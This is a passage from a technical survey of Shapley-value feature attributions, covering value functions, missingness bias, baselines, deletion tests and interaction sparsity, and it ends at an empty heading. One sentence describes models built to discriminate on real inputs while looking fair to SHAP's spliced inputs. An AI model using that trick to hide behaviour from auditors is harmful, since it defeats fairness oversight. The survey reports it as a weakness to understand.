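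Transformers accept inputs of varying length, so one can also delete the absent words or image patches instead of replacing them, and run the network on the rest. Deletion adds no artificial colour or filler word, but it can change what the remaining items mean, as when removing "not" turns "not good" into praise. Deleting a word also moves the later words forward unless they keep their original position numbers. If image patches keep theirs, the gaps can still reveal the outline of the missing object.

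Training a separate model on each subset of features, as Lipovetsky and Conklin did for linear regression, avoids giving any model unfamiliar inputs. The scores then measure how much a feature helps models of this type predict the label. With n features, this method requires 2ⁿ models, and only the one trained on all the features could be the model being explained.

Frye and colleagues used survey data in which ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs predict whether a person has taken LSD. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten answers, and computed the average gain in accuracy from each feature. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features. The theoretical reason is that if a model's output equals the true probability of the label given all the features, its conditional v(S) equals the true probability given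 the features in S. For a very accurate model, conditional scores therefore describe which features predict the label, whatever the model does internally.

### Should the scores describe the model or the data?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal function on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of a person or object from the number entered into the model. Changing that number doesn't change the person or object, or the other inputs. The average output after such an intervention is the marginal v(S), and computing it requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function and used marginal sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation is the right quantity and that estimating the conditional function more accurately makes SHAP worse.

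The argument against conditional scores is strongest when people want to know whether a model uses a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi's linear diabetes model ignores seven of its ten features, yet the conditional scores credited those seven too. In a fairness audit, such scores could lead people to believe that a model uses a sensitive feature when it doesn't. Shapley's dummy axiom still holds for the value function v, but not for the model, because learning the value of an ignored feature can change the expected output.

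Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional scores violate linearity, but their example doesn't support this. They explain the models y² and x with one feature each and x + y² with both. The scores of y don't add up because the list of features changed. If one explains all three models with both features, the scores of y are 11.25, 2 and 13.25, which do add up.

Frye and colleagues reply that training does not constrain a network's output on spliced inputs. In the first of two experiments, they trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when the entry for sex changes. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 percent of the data. Its marginal score for sex, aggregated over the data, fell to zero, while its conditional scores stayed similar to the original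 network's.

Frye and colleagues see this as hidden dependence on sex. The marginal score of zero correctly reflects that the new network ignores the entry for sex. It doesn't show that the network treats men and women alike, because other entries can reveal a person's sex. The conditional score doesn't show whether it treats them alike either, since a feature can get credit merely for being correlated with inputs the network uses. Comparing the predictions for men and women directly is a better test.

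The second experiment used artificial data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In one percent of the cases, the first five features showed the opposite bit, and an outlier detector learned to find these cases with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. The marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores failed far less often. Splicing together two ordinary cases with opposite bits produces what looks like an outlier, so the marginal function was measuring the detector's response to outliers created by the splicing.

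This is good evidence that spliced inputs can distort an explanation of why a case is unusual. But the correct answer in the test comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, so the test favours scores that reflect the data. Janzing and colleagues want to know how the detector responds to its inputs, which the experiment doesn't measure separately.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between conditional and marginal scores a "catch-22" and shows that conditional scores depend on which features are listed. Suppose the model is A·B, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Both features score 3/8. If we add a column C that is an exact copy of B, the conditional score of A rises to 5/12, even though the model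 and its predictions haven't changed. B and C get 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3, which is less than B's original 3/8. The marginal scores remain 3/8 for A and B, with 0 for C.

A different weakness of the marginal function is that its scores can depend on how the model extrapolates. If a dataset contains a column x₃ = x₁·x₂, for example, almost every spliced row violates this equation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave harmlessly on the spliced inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

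Part of the dispute arises because people are asking different questions. The marginal function suits questions about the effect of changing an entry, and the conditional function suits questions about the information a feature carries. A deep network's response to a spliced photograph is real behaviour, but it may have little to do with how the network handles ordinary photographs. Neither function is guaranteed to show how the network reached a particular prediction.

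### Proposals that combine the two

Some proposals use causal knowledge to decide which of two correlated features gets the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values, introduced by Christopher Frye and co-workers, keep the conditional function but average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. In the copied-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ gets 1/2 and its copy gets 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the scores are reversed, although the model reads only x₁. The method gives up symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues object that its results are sensitive to how much one knows about the causes.

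do-Shapley values, the subject of Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define v(S) as the expected outcome after an intervention that sets the features in S to their real values in a causal model of the world. Unlike a change to the program's entries, such an intervention also affects everything those features cause. If we take the model's output as the outcome in the copied-feature example, the scores are 1/2 and 0 when x₁ causes x₂ or when both have a common cause, because setting x₂ leaves x₁ alone. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, and each gets 1/4. The method thus reproduces the marginal or the conditional scores depending on the direction of causation.

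Defining a set's value by the causal effect of setting its features requires a causal graph of the features and data sufficient to determine the effects of interventions. Witter and colleagues prove that if the data are sufficient for each single feature, they are sufficient for all 2ⁿ sets. They also save computation by grouping sets with the same value. For example, if x₁ affects the outcome only through x₃, setting both has the same effect as setting x₃ alone. Causal graphs are available for some medical and economic data, but not for the pixels of a photograph.

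Other proposals seek a compromise without a causal graph, including *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). A simple version would sample as the marginal function does and discard any spliced input that could not occur. In the copied-feature example, this discards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each feature scores 1/4. So when two features are exact copies, any method that avoids impossible inputs must give some credit to the copy that the model ignores.

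### What software computes and what analysts see

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal function has become dominant in recent work, that the most widely used SHAP packages rely on it, and that the creators of SHAP advocated it in 2020. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) says that the conditional function "has become standard". Neither paper counts how often people use each function. Part of the confusion is that a method's code can differ from its definition, as it does for Kernel SHAP, so users need to check their software to know how it handles absent features.

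Conditional values have also become easier to compute for tabular data. The most accurate methods often fit a separate regression for each set S to predict the model's output from the features in S alone. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, for these regressions. TabPFN takes the training rows as part of its input, so the same network can handle every set S without retraining.

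Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN on five real datasets and on simulated data with eight features at four levels of correlation, for which they could compute the true Shapley values. In the simulation, methods that assumed normally distributed features did best because the features were normally distributed, but these methods did notably worse when the features had a different distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases and only slightly worse in the rest, and it took a fraction of the running time. Tree-based regressions had a small advantage when the model being explained was not smooth. The experiments use every set of features, so they are limited to tables with few columns.

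The fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is one of the few to compare how different ways of representing an absent feature affect users. None of the eight versions improved decisions, but they differed in how clear users found them and how confident users felt. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 is the average over all versions for clarity and the level without any explanation for confidence.

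| Replacement for absent features | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Random values within each feature's range | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered cases with a different output | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Real cases with a chosen output | 0.68 | 1.30 |

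Participants found the scores clearest when the method sampled each absent feature separately, which breaks every relation between those features. Replacing absent features with zero did best on a standard faithfulness test, which removes the highest-scoring features first, but participants rated it the most confusing. Conditional scores raised participants' confidence the most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend versions based on sampled data for clarity, but advise caution with conditional and counterfactual versions because of their effect on confidence.

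The participants rated clarity and confidence but did not say which version they preferred. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained networks to predict the Shapley values so that they could compare all eight versions at the same speed. The predicted top feature matched the reference calculation 63 percent of the time for the conditional version, compared with 80 to 82 percent for the two marginal versions, so approximation errors may have influenced the ratings. The cases were rows of a table with named, meaningful columns, and the researchers caution that the results may differ for images and text.

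## How networks respond to masked inputs

A network processes any replacement for a masked feature as it would any other input. The Shapley value treats the resulting change in the output as the effect of losing the feature, but part of that change may be the network's response to the replacement.

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a network's predictions caused by the masking itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumour". Blacking out patches that don't contain the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A Shapley calculation would therefore give those patches some credit for the diagnosis. Over many scans, the errors consistently favour "healthy".

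### Measuring the shift

To measure missingness bias, one runs the network on a set of unmasked inputs and records the fraction q_c that it assigns to each class c. One then masks every feature independently with a fixed probability and records the new fractions p_c. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of fractions:

bias = Σ over all classes c of p_c · ln(p_c / q_c).

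If the network classifies 60 percent of the complete scans as "tumour" but only 20 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.33. If masking doesn't change the fractions, the bias is zero.

This measure can miss errors because it compares only totals. If the network labels half the scans "tumour" and masking reverses every prediction, the fractions remain at one half and the bias is zero.

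The bias measure can also show a bias when the network is working correctly. Suppose 60 percent of scans show a tumour and the mask covers the entire image. The best guess is then "tumour" every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. Comparing average probabilities instead of predicted classes would avoid this problem, because a network that assigns a 60 percent probability of tumour to every fully masked scan has the right average.

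### Black patches and dropped patches

The term "missingness bias" and the measure of it come from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by Saachi Jain, Hadi Salman and colleagues. They blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a convolutional network's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle". A convolutional layer computes each value from a small window of neighbouring pixels, so it needs a complete grid. It responds to the edges of a black square as it would to those of any other object.

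A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so it can run with the masked patches left out. Jain and colleagues found that transformers with dropped patches kept their original predictions much better than convolutional networks with blacked-out patches.

The transformer architecture alone doesn't prevent the bias, since the network that misread the brain scan was a vision transformer with blacked-out patches. Hiding the absent patches from the transformer's attention, which has much the same effect as dropping them, may not be enough either. When Sridhar and colleagues tried this on three sets of medical images, the bias on one set fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. On two of three tabular datasets, boosted trees with built-in support for missing values had more bias than the same trees with mean values filled in.

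Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal raised a more general objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Training determines how a network responds to inputs like its training data, but its response to unfamiliar masked inputs also depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. Two networks can therefore agree on all ordinary inputs and still receive different explanations, as the models with a copied feature did under the marginal value function. Hase and colleagues recommend including masked inputs in training, although this changes the network being explained.

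### MCal, a correction of the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its outputs. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on complete inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Mask random features of the same inputs and record the network's raw scores z, one for each of the m classes.
3. Fit an m × m matrix W and a list of m numbers b so that the corrected scores Wz + b predict the class from step 1. The fit minimises the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the corrected scores give to that class.
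4. When computing an explanation, apply the correction to the network's output on every masked input.

For the four classes of brain scan, the correction has only 16 + 4 = 20 parameters. It is a logistic regression with the network's scores as predictors. Each training run on the image data took at most five seconds.

Much of the effect comes from the list b. The derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero at the minimum, so the average corrected probability of each class on the masked inputs equals the fraction of complete inputs that the network assigned to that class. The average therefore can't drift towards "healthy" on the data used for fitting.

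The bias depends strongly on how many features are masked, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate. They used 16 rates for images and 10 each for text and tables.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets. The models were vision transformers for brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two sets of exam questions, and boosted trees for three tables of patient data. MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one of the imaging datasets and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of the tables. Retraining the model on masked inputs worked best on the brain scans, where it left a bias of 0.0007. It left a bias of about 0.02 to 0.03 on the other images and about 0.006 on the tables.

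The comparison with retraining is somewhat uneven, because MCal used a different correction for each masking rate, while each retrained model had to handle all rates. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all raw scores by the same number, barely changed the bias, as expected, because the division never changes which class has the highest score. In 2025, Thomas Decker, Volker Tresp and Florian Buettner studied a related problem, in which masking distorts the model's confidence rather than its choice of class.

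### What calibrating the outputs cannot fix

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, because a linear correction of the outputs removes it. Their results support this conclusion for class frequencies, but it does not extend to attributions, because the Shapley value is linear.

Suppose we explain a raw score and use one correction for all masking rates. The corrected score for class c is a weighted sum of the original scores plus the constant b_c. By linearity, the corrected Shapley value of feature i is

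W_c1 · φᵢ(z₁) + … + W_cm · φᵢ(z_m),

where φᵢ(z₁) is the feature's Shapley value for the original score of class 1, and so on. The constant b_c has disappeared, because it contributes equally to every masked input. The correction therefore only recombines attributions that the network already had. For a two-class model with a single raw score, it multiplies every attribution by the same number.

If blacking out a patch lowers the tumour score by 1 regardless of what the patch contains, every patch gets 1 too much credit. Adding a constant to the score can restore the right number of "tumour" predictions, but each patch keeps its extra credit. This correction has more effect on attributions for probabilities, because probabilities are not a linear function of the raw scores.

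Using a separate correction for each masking rate can remove the extra credit, but it can also break the dummy axiom. Take a network with two features that ignores the second. Its raw score is 2 if the first feature is present and 0 if it is masked. Suppose the corrections add 0.5 for every masked feature:

| Features present | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| first | 2 | 2.5 |
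| second | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Adding the second feature lowers the corrected score by 0.5 in both orders, entirely because a different correction is applied. The feature's Shapley value is therefore −0.5, even though the network never uses it.

No correction of this kind can recover information that the network's outputs don't contain. If a masked scan with a visible tumour and one without a tumour produce the same raw scores, they also get the same corrected scores. A patch that was black before masking still gets no credit under a single correction.

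### Missing words in language models

For text, Sridhar and colleagues replaced absent words with the string "UNKWORDS". Llama wasn't trained to treat this string as a gap, so it processes the string as part of the question. Fine-tuning helped less here than elsewhere. After training on masked questions, the bias was still 0.17 on one set of exam questions and 0.15 on the other, more than five times the highest value for the retrained image models.

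The classes in this test are the answer letters, so a high bias means the model favours certain letters when the question is incomplete. Some of this bias may have little to do with the filler string. If nine tenths of the words are missing, the model often has to guess, and any tendency to guess certain letters counts as bias.

Deleting words or hiding them from the model's attention avoids inserting strange filler, but Sridhar and colleagues point out that the result still depends on word position.

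They also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a model available only through an online service. In one question about a choice of drug, the correction increased the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and reduced that of "suprapubic" (above the pubic bone). They say the new scores may be closer to clinical reasoning but call for expert review and further tests. Doctors' approval of the new scores would show only that the explanation is plausible, since the model may have relied on "suprapubic". MCal also needs the model's raw output scores, which some online services don't provide.

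### Masked models and retrained models

If masking a trained model were a good substitute for training a separate model on every subset of features, the two approaches would give similar Shapley values. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) compares the two approaches for parts of a network instead of input features. It studies networks that process graphs such as molecules. Each module in these networks passes information along one kind of relation, for example from bonds to the atoms they connect.

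Papillon and Miolane trained a separate network for each of the 64 subsets of six modules, in twelve combinations of dataset and training settings and with three random seeds, for a total of 2,304 networks. They also trained networks with all six modules for five epochs (passes through the data), then switched modules off without further training. The Shapley values from the two procedures correlated at only 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.52). The correlation was 0.32 when they scored the masked networks by accuracy instead of raw outputs.

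The correlation varied widely between datasets. It was 0.94 for Cora, a network of scientific papers, and −0.37 for MUTAG, a set of molecules. Scoring by accuracy changed the MUTAG result to 0.89. With only six modules per dataset, a few changes in rank can change the correlation a lot.

The masked scores may be correct despite the weak agreement. If two modules supply the same information, a trained network may rely on only one of them. Switching that module off hurts performance, but a network trained without it can learn to use the other. The two procedures also differed in training time, in the data used for scoring and, for the main figure, in the quantity scored, so the disagreement may have causes other than masking.

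### Comparing baselines

In medicine, features are often missing from the real data too. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied models that predict whether mild cognitive impairment will develop into Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Complete records were available for 307 patients. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly types of data, such as brain imaging and spinal fluid tests, and filled the gaps in five ways. Between 12 and 23 percent of the total absolute attribution went to tests whose results the model never received, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution.

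The amount of phantom attribution, meaning attribution given to a missing input, depends on the reference value that represents an absent feature in the Shapley calculation. Suppose a model's risk score is 0.1 + 0.2·PET, where PET is the result of a brain scan, and the software fills in a missing result with the average of 0.5. If the reference value is also 0.5, adding the filled-in value doesn't change the score, so its Shapley value is 0. If the reference value is 0, the same missing scan gets 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. Both values correctly describe the model's arithmetic, but a doctor could take the 0.1 as evidence about the patient. Kamalov also had language models turn the attributions into written reports, and more phantom attribution made the reports more likely to cite a test the patient never had.

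An experiment in *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that the baseline matters little. The method explains neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physical equations. One predicts how fluid flows through ground whose permeability varies from place to place, and another predicts how a substance spreads while the surrounding material absorbs part of it. *OperatorSHAP* represents absent cells of the input grid either by zero or by the average over the sample.

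They measured faithfulness by how well the sum of the visible cells' scores predicts the output on random masked inputs, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They found that the choice of baseline had no meaningful effect on faithfulness, but the scores were completely different between baselines. The table gives median results for 1,024 cells. The last column compares accurate reference scores computed under each baseline.

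| Problem | Faithfulness, zero baseline | Faithfulness, average baseline | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous ground | 0.950 | 0.985 | −0.24 |
| Diffusion with absorption | 0.994 | 0.915 | −0.02 |

Estimation error is an unlikely explanation, because Integrated Gradients, which doesn't use sampled masks, had a median correlation above 0.95 with the reference scores in all four cases. For the flow problem, the physics is a better explanation. Setting a masked cell's permeability to zero turns it into a solid block, so the cells around the point of interest get most of the credit because they control whether fluid can reach it. When masked cells have average permeability, fluid passes through them, and credit spreads over the whole grid.

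Faithfulness can stay high in both cases because each set of scores is tested on masks built with its own baseline. For the function 3x₁ + x₂ with the input (2, 4), a baseline of 0 for both features gives scores of 6 and 4, and a baseline of 3 gives −3 and 1. Each pair of scores perfectly predicts the outputs on its own masked inputs, but the pairs differ on which feature contributes more and whether x₁ raises the output. Stiller and colleagues advise reporting the baseline with the scores.

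The same caution applies to *TN-SHAP-G*, which reports that its single-feature scores are robust to the choice of baseline. The experiment tested three baselines for the features of absent atoms in small molecules (average features, all zeros and all ones) and measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores.

| Baseline | Similarity for single atoms | Similarity for pairs | Standard deviation of the output across masks |
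|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.20 |
| Zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.24 |
| Ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 6.45 |

Each row compares estimates with exact scores for the same baseline, so the results measure estimation error, not whether the three baselines give similar scores. The last column suggests that the scores might differ between baselines. The network's output varies about 30 times as much with a baseline of ones as with average features. The atom features are categories, so an atom with ones everywhere belongs to every category, which no real atom does.

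### Deletion tests that use the same mask

A deletion test removes features in order of attribution score, highest first, and measures how quickly the network's output falls. A fast fall is taken as evidence that the highest-scoring features are the ones the network uses. But if the test removes features with the same mask used to compute the scores, an artefact of that mask can also make the output fall faster.

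Suppose an image has two patches, one with a dog and one with sky, and the network's score for "dog" is 3. Blacking out the dog lowers the score by 1. Blacking out the sky lowers it by 2, but only because black squares there disrupt the network. An explanation based on black patches therefore gives the sky 2 and the dog 1. A deletion test with black patches then removes the sky first, and the score goes from 3 to 1 to 0. An explanation that ranked the dog first would do worse on this test because the score would fall more slowly, from 3 to 2 to 0. If the test instead filled the sky patch with realistic sky, removing the sky would not change the score, and the explanation that ranked the dog first would do better.

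Papillon and Miolane used a deletion test to compare explanations of networks for molecules. They removed atoms, bonds and rings as their own method does, by setting their features to zero and cutting their connections. The score is the average probability of the predicted class during removal, so lower is better. On one dataset, their Shapley values scored 0.218 and masking one part at a time scored 0.254, while Gradient×Input scored 0.552 and a random order 0.545. The two methods that did well use the same kind of removal as the test, whereas Gradient×Input is computed only on the intact molecule. Gradient×Input may be a poor explanation here, but this test can't separate that from the effect of this difference.

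Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model improved after calibration with MCal. They measured sufficiency, the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the highest-ranked features remain. But MCal trains the corrected outputs on masked inputs to match the prediction on the full input, so this fall should shrink on average even for a random ranking. To show that the rankings improved, one would have to compare them with random rankings on the same calibrated model.

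Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test in 2019 that removes the highest-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new network on what is left. Masked inputs then match the new network's training data, but the new network may learn to use features that the original one ignored.

Attributions can be checked without relying on masking when the correct answer is known. Papillon and Miolane used molecules in which chemists know which group of atoms determines the label. When they also represented rings as separate parts of the input, their method found a set of parts that was the same size as the known group but produced a higher output in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and how they represented the rings. The network may have learned to use other evidence, or it may respond oddly to molecules with missing parts.

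Masking can also remove too little. In the standard version of these networks, a ring's features are the sum of its atoms' features and don't change when the atoms are masked, so the network can still use information about the masked atoms. For molecules with benzene rings, the average overlap between the explanation and the known group was 0.51. Recomputing the ring features after each masking raised it to 0.56. Training new networks in which all bonds and rings had the same constant features raised it to 0.73, so the leftover information accounts for only part of the difference between 0.51 and 0.73.

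## Whether trained networks rely on only a few interactions

A network with ten input features has 1,024 Harsanyi dividends for each input, one per subset of the features. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that only a few of them matter. On every masked version of the input, the network's output should be close to the sum of only the large dividends whose features are all present. Ren and colleagues reported that 10 to 100 dividends were enough for most of the networks they tested on sentences, images and tables.

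The full set of dividends reproduces any function's outputs exactly, so evidence that a trained network relies on only a few interactions has to come from sparsity, meaning that most of its dividends are close to zero.

The dividends of a table of 1,024 independent random outputs are not sparse. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proves that random noise in the outputs gives the dividend of k features a variance 2ᵏ times that of the noise. The dividend of all ten features is therefore typically 32 times as large as the random outputs. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the 1,024 dividends would exceed 5 percent of the largest one, so a trained network in which only 50 do is clearly different from a random table.

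### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, look for conditions that guarantee sparsity. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masked inputs with m features present. The conditions are:

- Size limit: no set of more than M features has a non-zero dividend, where M is smaller than n.
- Rising average: ū(m) never falls as m grows.
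- Gradual loss: for some positive number p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

An input with half of its features masked keeps at least half of the average effect when p = 1 and at least a quarter when p = 2.

The proof works with A(k), the sum of the dividends of all sets of k features. A random selection of m features includes any given set of k features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

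ū(m) = Σ over k from 1 to M of ( C(m, k) / C(n, k) ) · A(k), for m of at least M.

Gradual loss limits ū(n) to nᵖ times ū(1). From this, Ren and colleagues derive that A(k) is of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction term. The number R(k) of dividends of at least size τ then satisfies

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / ( τ · |η(k)| ),

where η(k) is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same dividends. For a fixed p, the bound grows like a power of n, while the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

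The weak point is η(k), which is close to zero when positive and negative dividends cancel. None of the three conditions prevents this. In a constructed example that is not from the paper, each of ten features has a dividend of 1, and every set of three to seven features has a dividend of 1 or −1, with equally many of each sign among the sets of each size. All other dividends are zero. The positive and negative dividends of these sets cancel in the averages, so ū(m) = m, and all three conditions hold with M = 7 and p = 1, even though 922 of the 1,024 dividends have absolute value 1.

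Ren and colleagues treat strong cancellation as a separate case and acknowledge that their bound is much higher there. In effect, the theorem has a fourth condition, limited cancellation, which one can check only by computing the dividends that the theorem is meant to limit.

### When the conditions fail

The size limit on interactions fails when any one of many features is enough to produce the output. Suppose a network recognises sky if at least one of ten patches is blue. This OR function has 1,023 non-zero dividends, each 1 or −1, including one for the set of all ten patches.

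The sickness score from Lundberg and Lee's experiment violates the condition that the average output rises as more inputs are present, because the score is 5 with one symptom and 2 with both. The average can also fall when explaining a class that the network rejects, since showing more of the picture may make that class less likely. Ren and colleagues avoid this case by explaining the correct class or the word the model predicts.

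Gradual loss holds only with a very large p if the answer depends on every feature. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether the number of 1s among ten binary digits is odd, and measured values of p between 9.9 and 19.7. With ten features and p = 10, nᵖ is ten billion, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the number of dividends, since there are only 1,024 in total. On language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5.

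### Counting large dividends

To test the theorem, Ren and colleagues gave three language models the opening words of paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and explained the log odds of the next word. They also tested a five-layer perceptron, a fully connected network, on data about television news. They counted a dividend as large if it exceeded 5 percent of the largest dividend for the language models, or 10 percent for the perceptron.

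| Model | Inputs with a rising average | Large dividends, out of 1,024 | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |
| Perceptron | not reported | 54 | 229 |

These numbers are far below the two thirds expected from a random table. But a list of 30 to 50 effects for ten words is not a short explanation, and the number varies a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, almost twice the average.

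The theorem explains only part of this sparsity. The researchers set M to 9, so the size limit excluded just one of the 1,024 dividends. Sentences without a rising average also had fairly few large dividends, averaging 43, 80 and 66 for the three language models.

Before counting, the researchers also shifted each output by up to 4 percent of the total change v(N) − v(∅), choosing the shifts that made the interactions as sparse as possible. This is reasonable because small fluctuations add up in the dividends of large sets. But the dividend of five features combines 32 outputs, so shifts of 4 percent can change it by up to 128 percent of the total change. The numbers in the table therefore describe outputs that were slightly altered in favour of sparsity.

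In earlier experiments on more kinds of data, Ren and colleagues also found a few large dividends and many small ones. They tested convolutional networks for digits and faces, networks for three-dimensional point clouds, and perceptrons for tabular data, using 50 to 500 inputs per dataset. They again set the threshold at 5 percent of the largest dividend.

All of these experiments come from Zhang's group, but other researchers have relevant results. ProxySPEX needed only about 200 Fourier coefficients, but that is a different kind of sparsity, because a single Fourier term for ten features corresponds to 1,024 non-zero dividends. The OddSHAP comparison suggested that interactions among five or more features matter in DistilBERT, which is consistent with a size limit of, say, nine.

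### AND and OR interactions

It takes few Harsanyi dividends to describe an AND but many to describe an OR. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) therefore adds OR interactions to the AND interactions, which are the Harsanyi dividends. An OR interaction counts when at least one of its features is present. For example, in a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative.

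If OR interactions explain the whole output, the one for a non-empty set S is

I_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T).

For (x₁ OR x₂), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the OR interaction is −(0 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 1 for the pair and 0 for each input alone. The OR of ten blue patches likewise becomes one OR interaction instead of 1,023 AND interactions.

Using both kinds requires splitting each output v(T) into a part for the AND interactions and a part for the OR interactions. Every split reproduces the outputs exactly. Li and Zhang choose the one that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all interactions, which tends to make many of them zero. The sickness score has dividends of 5, 5 and −8, whose absolute values sum to 18. The best split has only an OR interaction of 5 and an AND interaction of −3, whose absolute values sum to 8. This is close to how a person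 might describe the rule, as 5 for either symptom, minus 3 for having both.

The drawback is that the description is no longer unique. There are about twice as many interactions as outputs, so different combinations of interactions fit the same outputs. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₁ OR x₂) when both inputs are 0 or 1. The absolute values sum to 2 in both versions, so the criterion doesn't distinguish two independent effects with no interaction from two interactions with no independent effects.

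Chen and colleagues found that this problem is serious in practice. They ran the extraction twice on the same BERT model and input, starting from different splits, and compared the 100 largest interactions of each kind. Only 21 percent were the same. They attribute the difference to local minima, but the quantity being minimised is convex, so all its local minima are equally good. The two runs must therefore have reached equally good solutions or stopped too early. In either case, a short list of AND and OR interactions that reproduces the outputs need not be the only such list or the one the network uses.

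### Transfer across inputs and networks

If interactions are units of a network's reasoning, the same ones should appear on many inputs. Ren and colleagues computed dividends for PointNet++, a point-cloud classifier, on a set of motorbikes. The combination of the light and the front wheel usually had a positive dividend, while that of the front wheel and two parts of the frame usually had a negative one. They also cite an earlier study by Li and Zhang, which found that the large dividends of different inputs from the same category overlapped considerably. People had marked corresponding parts on every object in these experiments, so the comparison shows transfer between sets of named parts.

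Ren and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if every input had its own large dividends, the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns, which would contradict sparsity. But their theorem limits only the number of large dividends for each input. A network could satisfy it with 30 large dividends on each of a million inputs, even if no two inputs shared any.

The evidence for transfer between networks is weaker. In their work on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights. For each set of features, they compared the absolute values of the two networks' dividends, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. This ratio is 1 if the absolute values are identical. For five-layer perceptrons it was between 0.25 and 0.40. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead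 the network, raised it to between 0.45 and 0.63. The ratio ignores signs, so dividends of 2 and −2 for the same set count as identical.

Chen and colleagues look for shared interactions by extracting them from two networks at once. For each set of features, they mainly penalise the larger of the two networks' interactions, so a strong interaction in one network adds little to the penalty if the other network has it too. They applied this method to two sizes of BERT, to LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and to two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The networks shared more interactions than when these were extracted separately, and interactions among small sets of features were shared more often than those among large sets.

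The method optimises for this overlap, and the freedom to choose the split gives it much room to do so. Greater overlap shows that the networks work alike only if it exceeds what the method would find in two unrelated networks. Noise also makes the interactions of larger sets less stable, which may explain part of the difference between small and large sets.

### How interactions change during training

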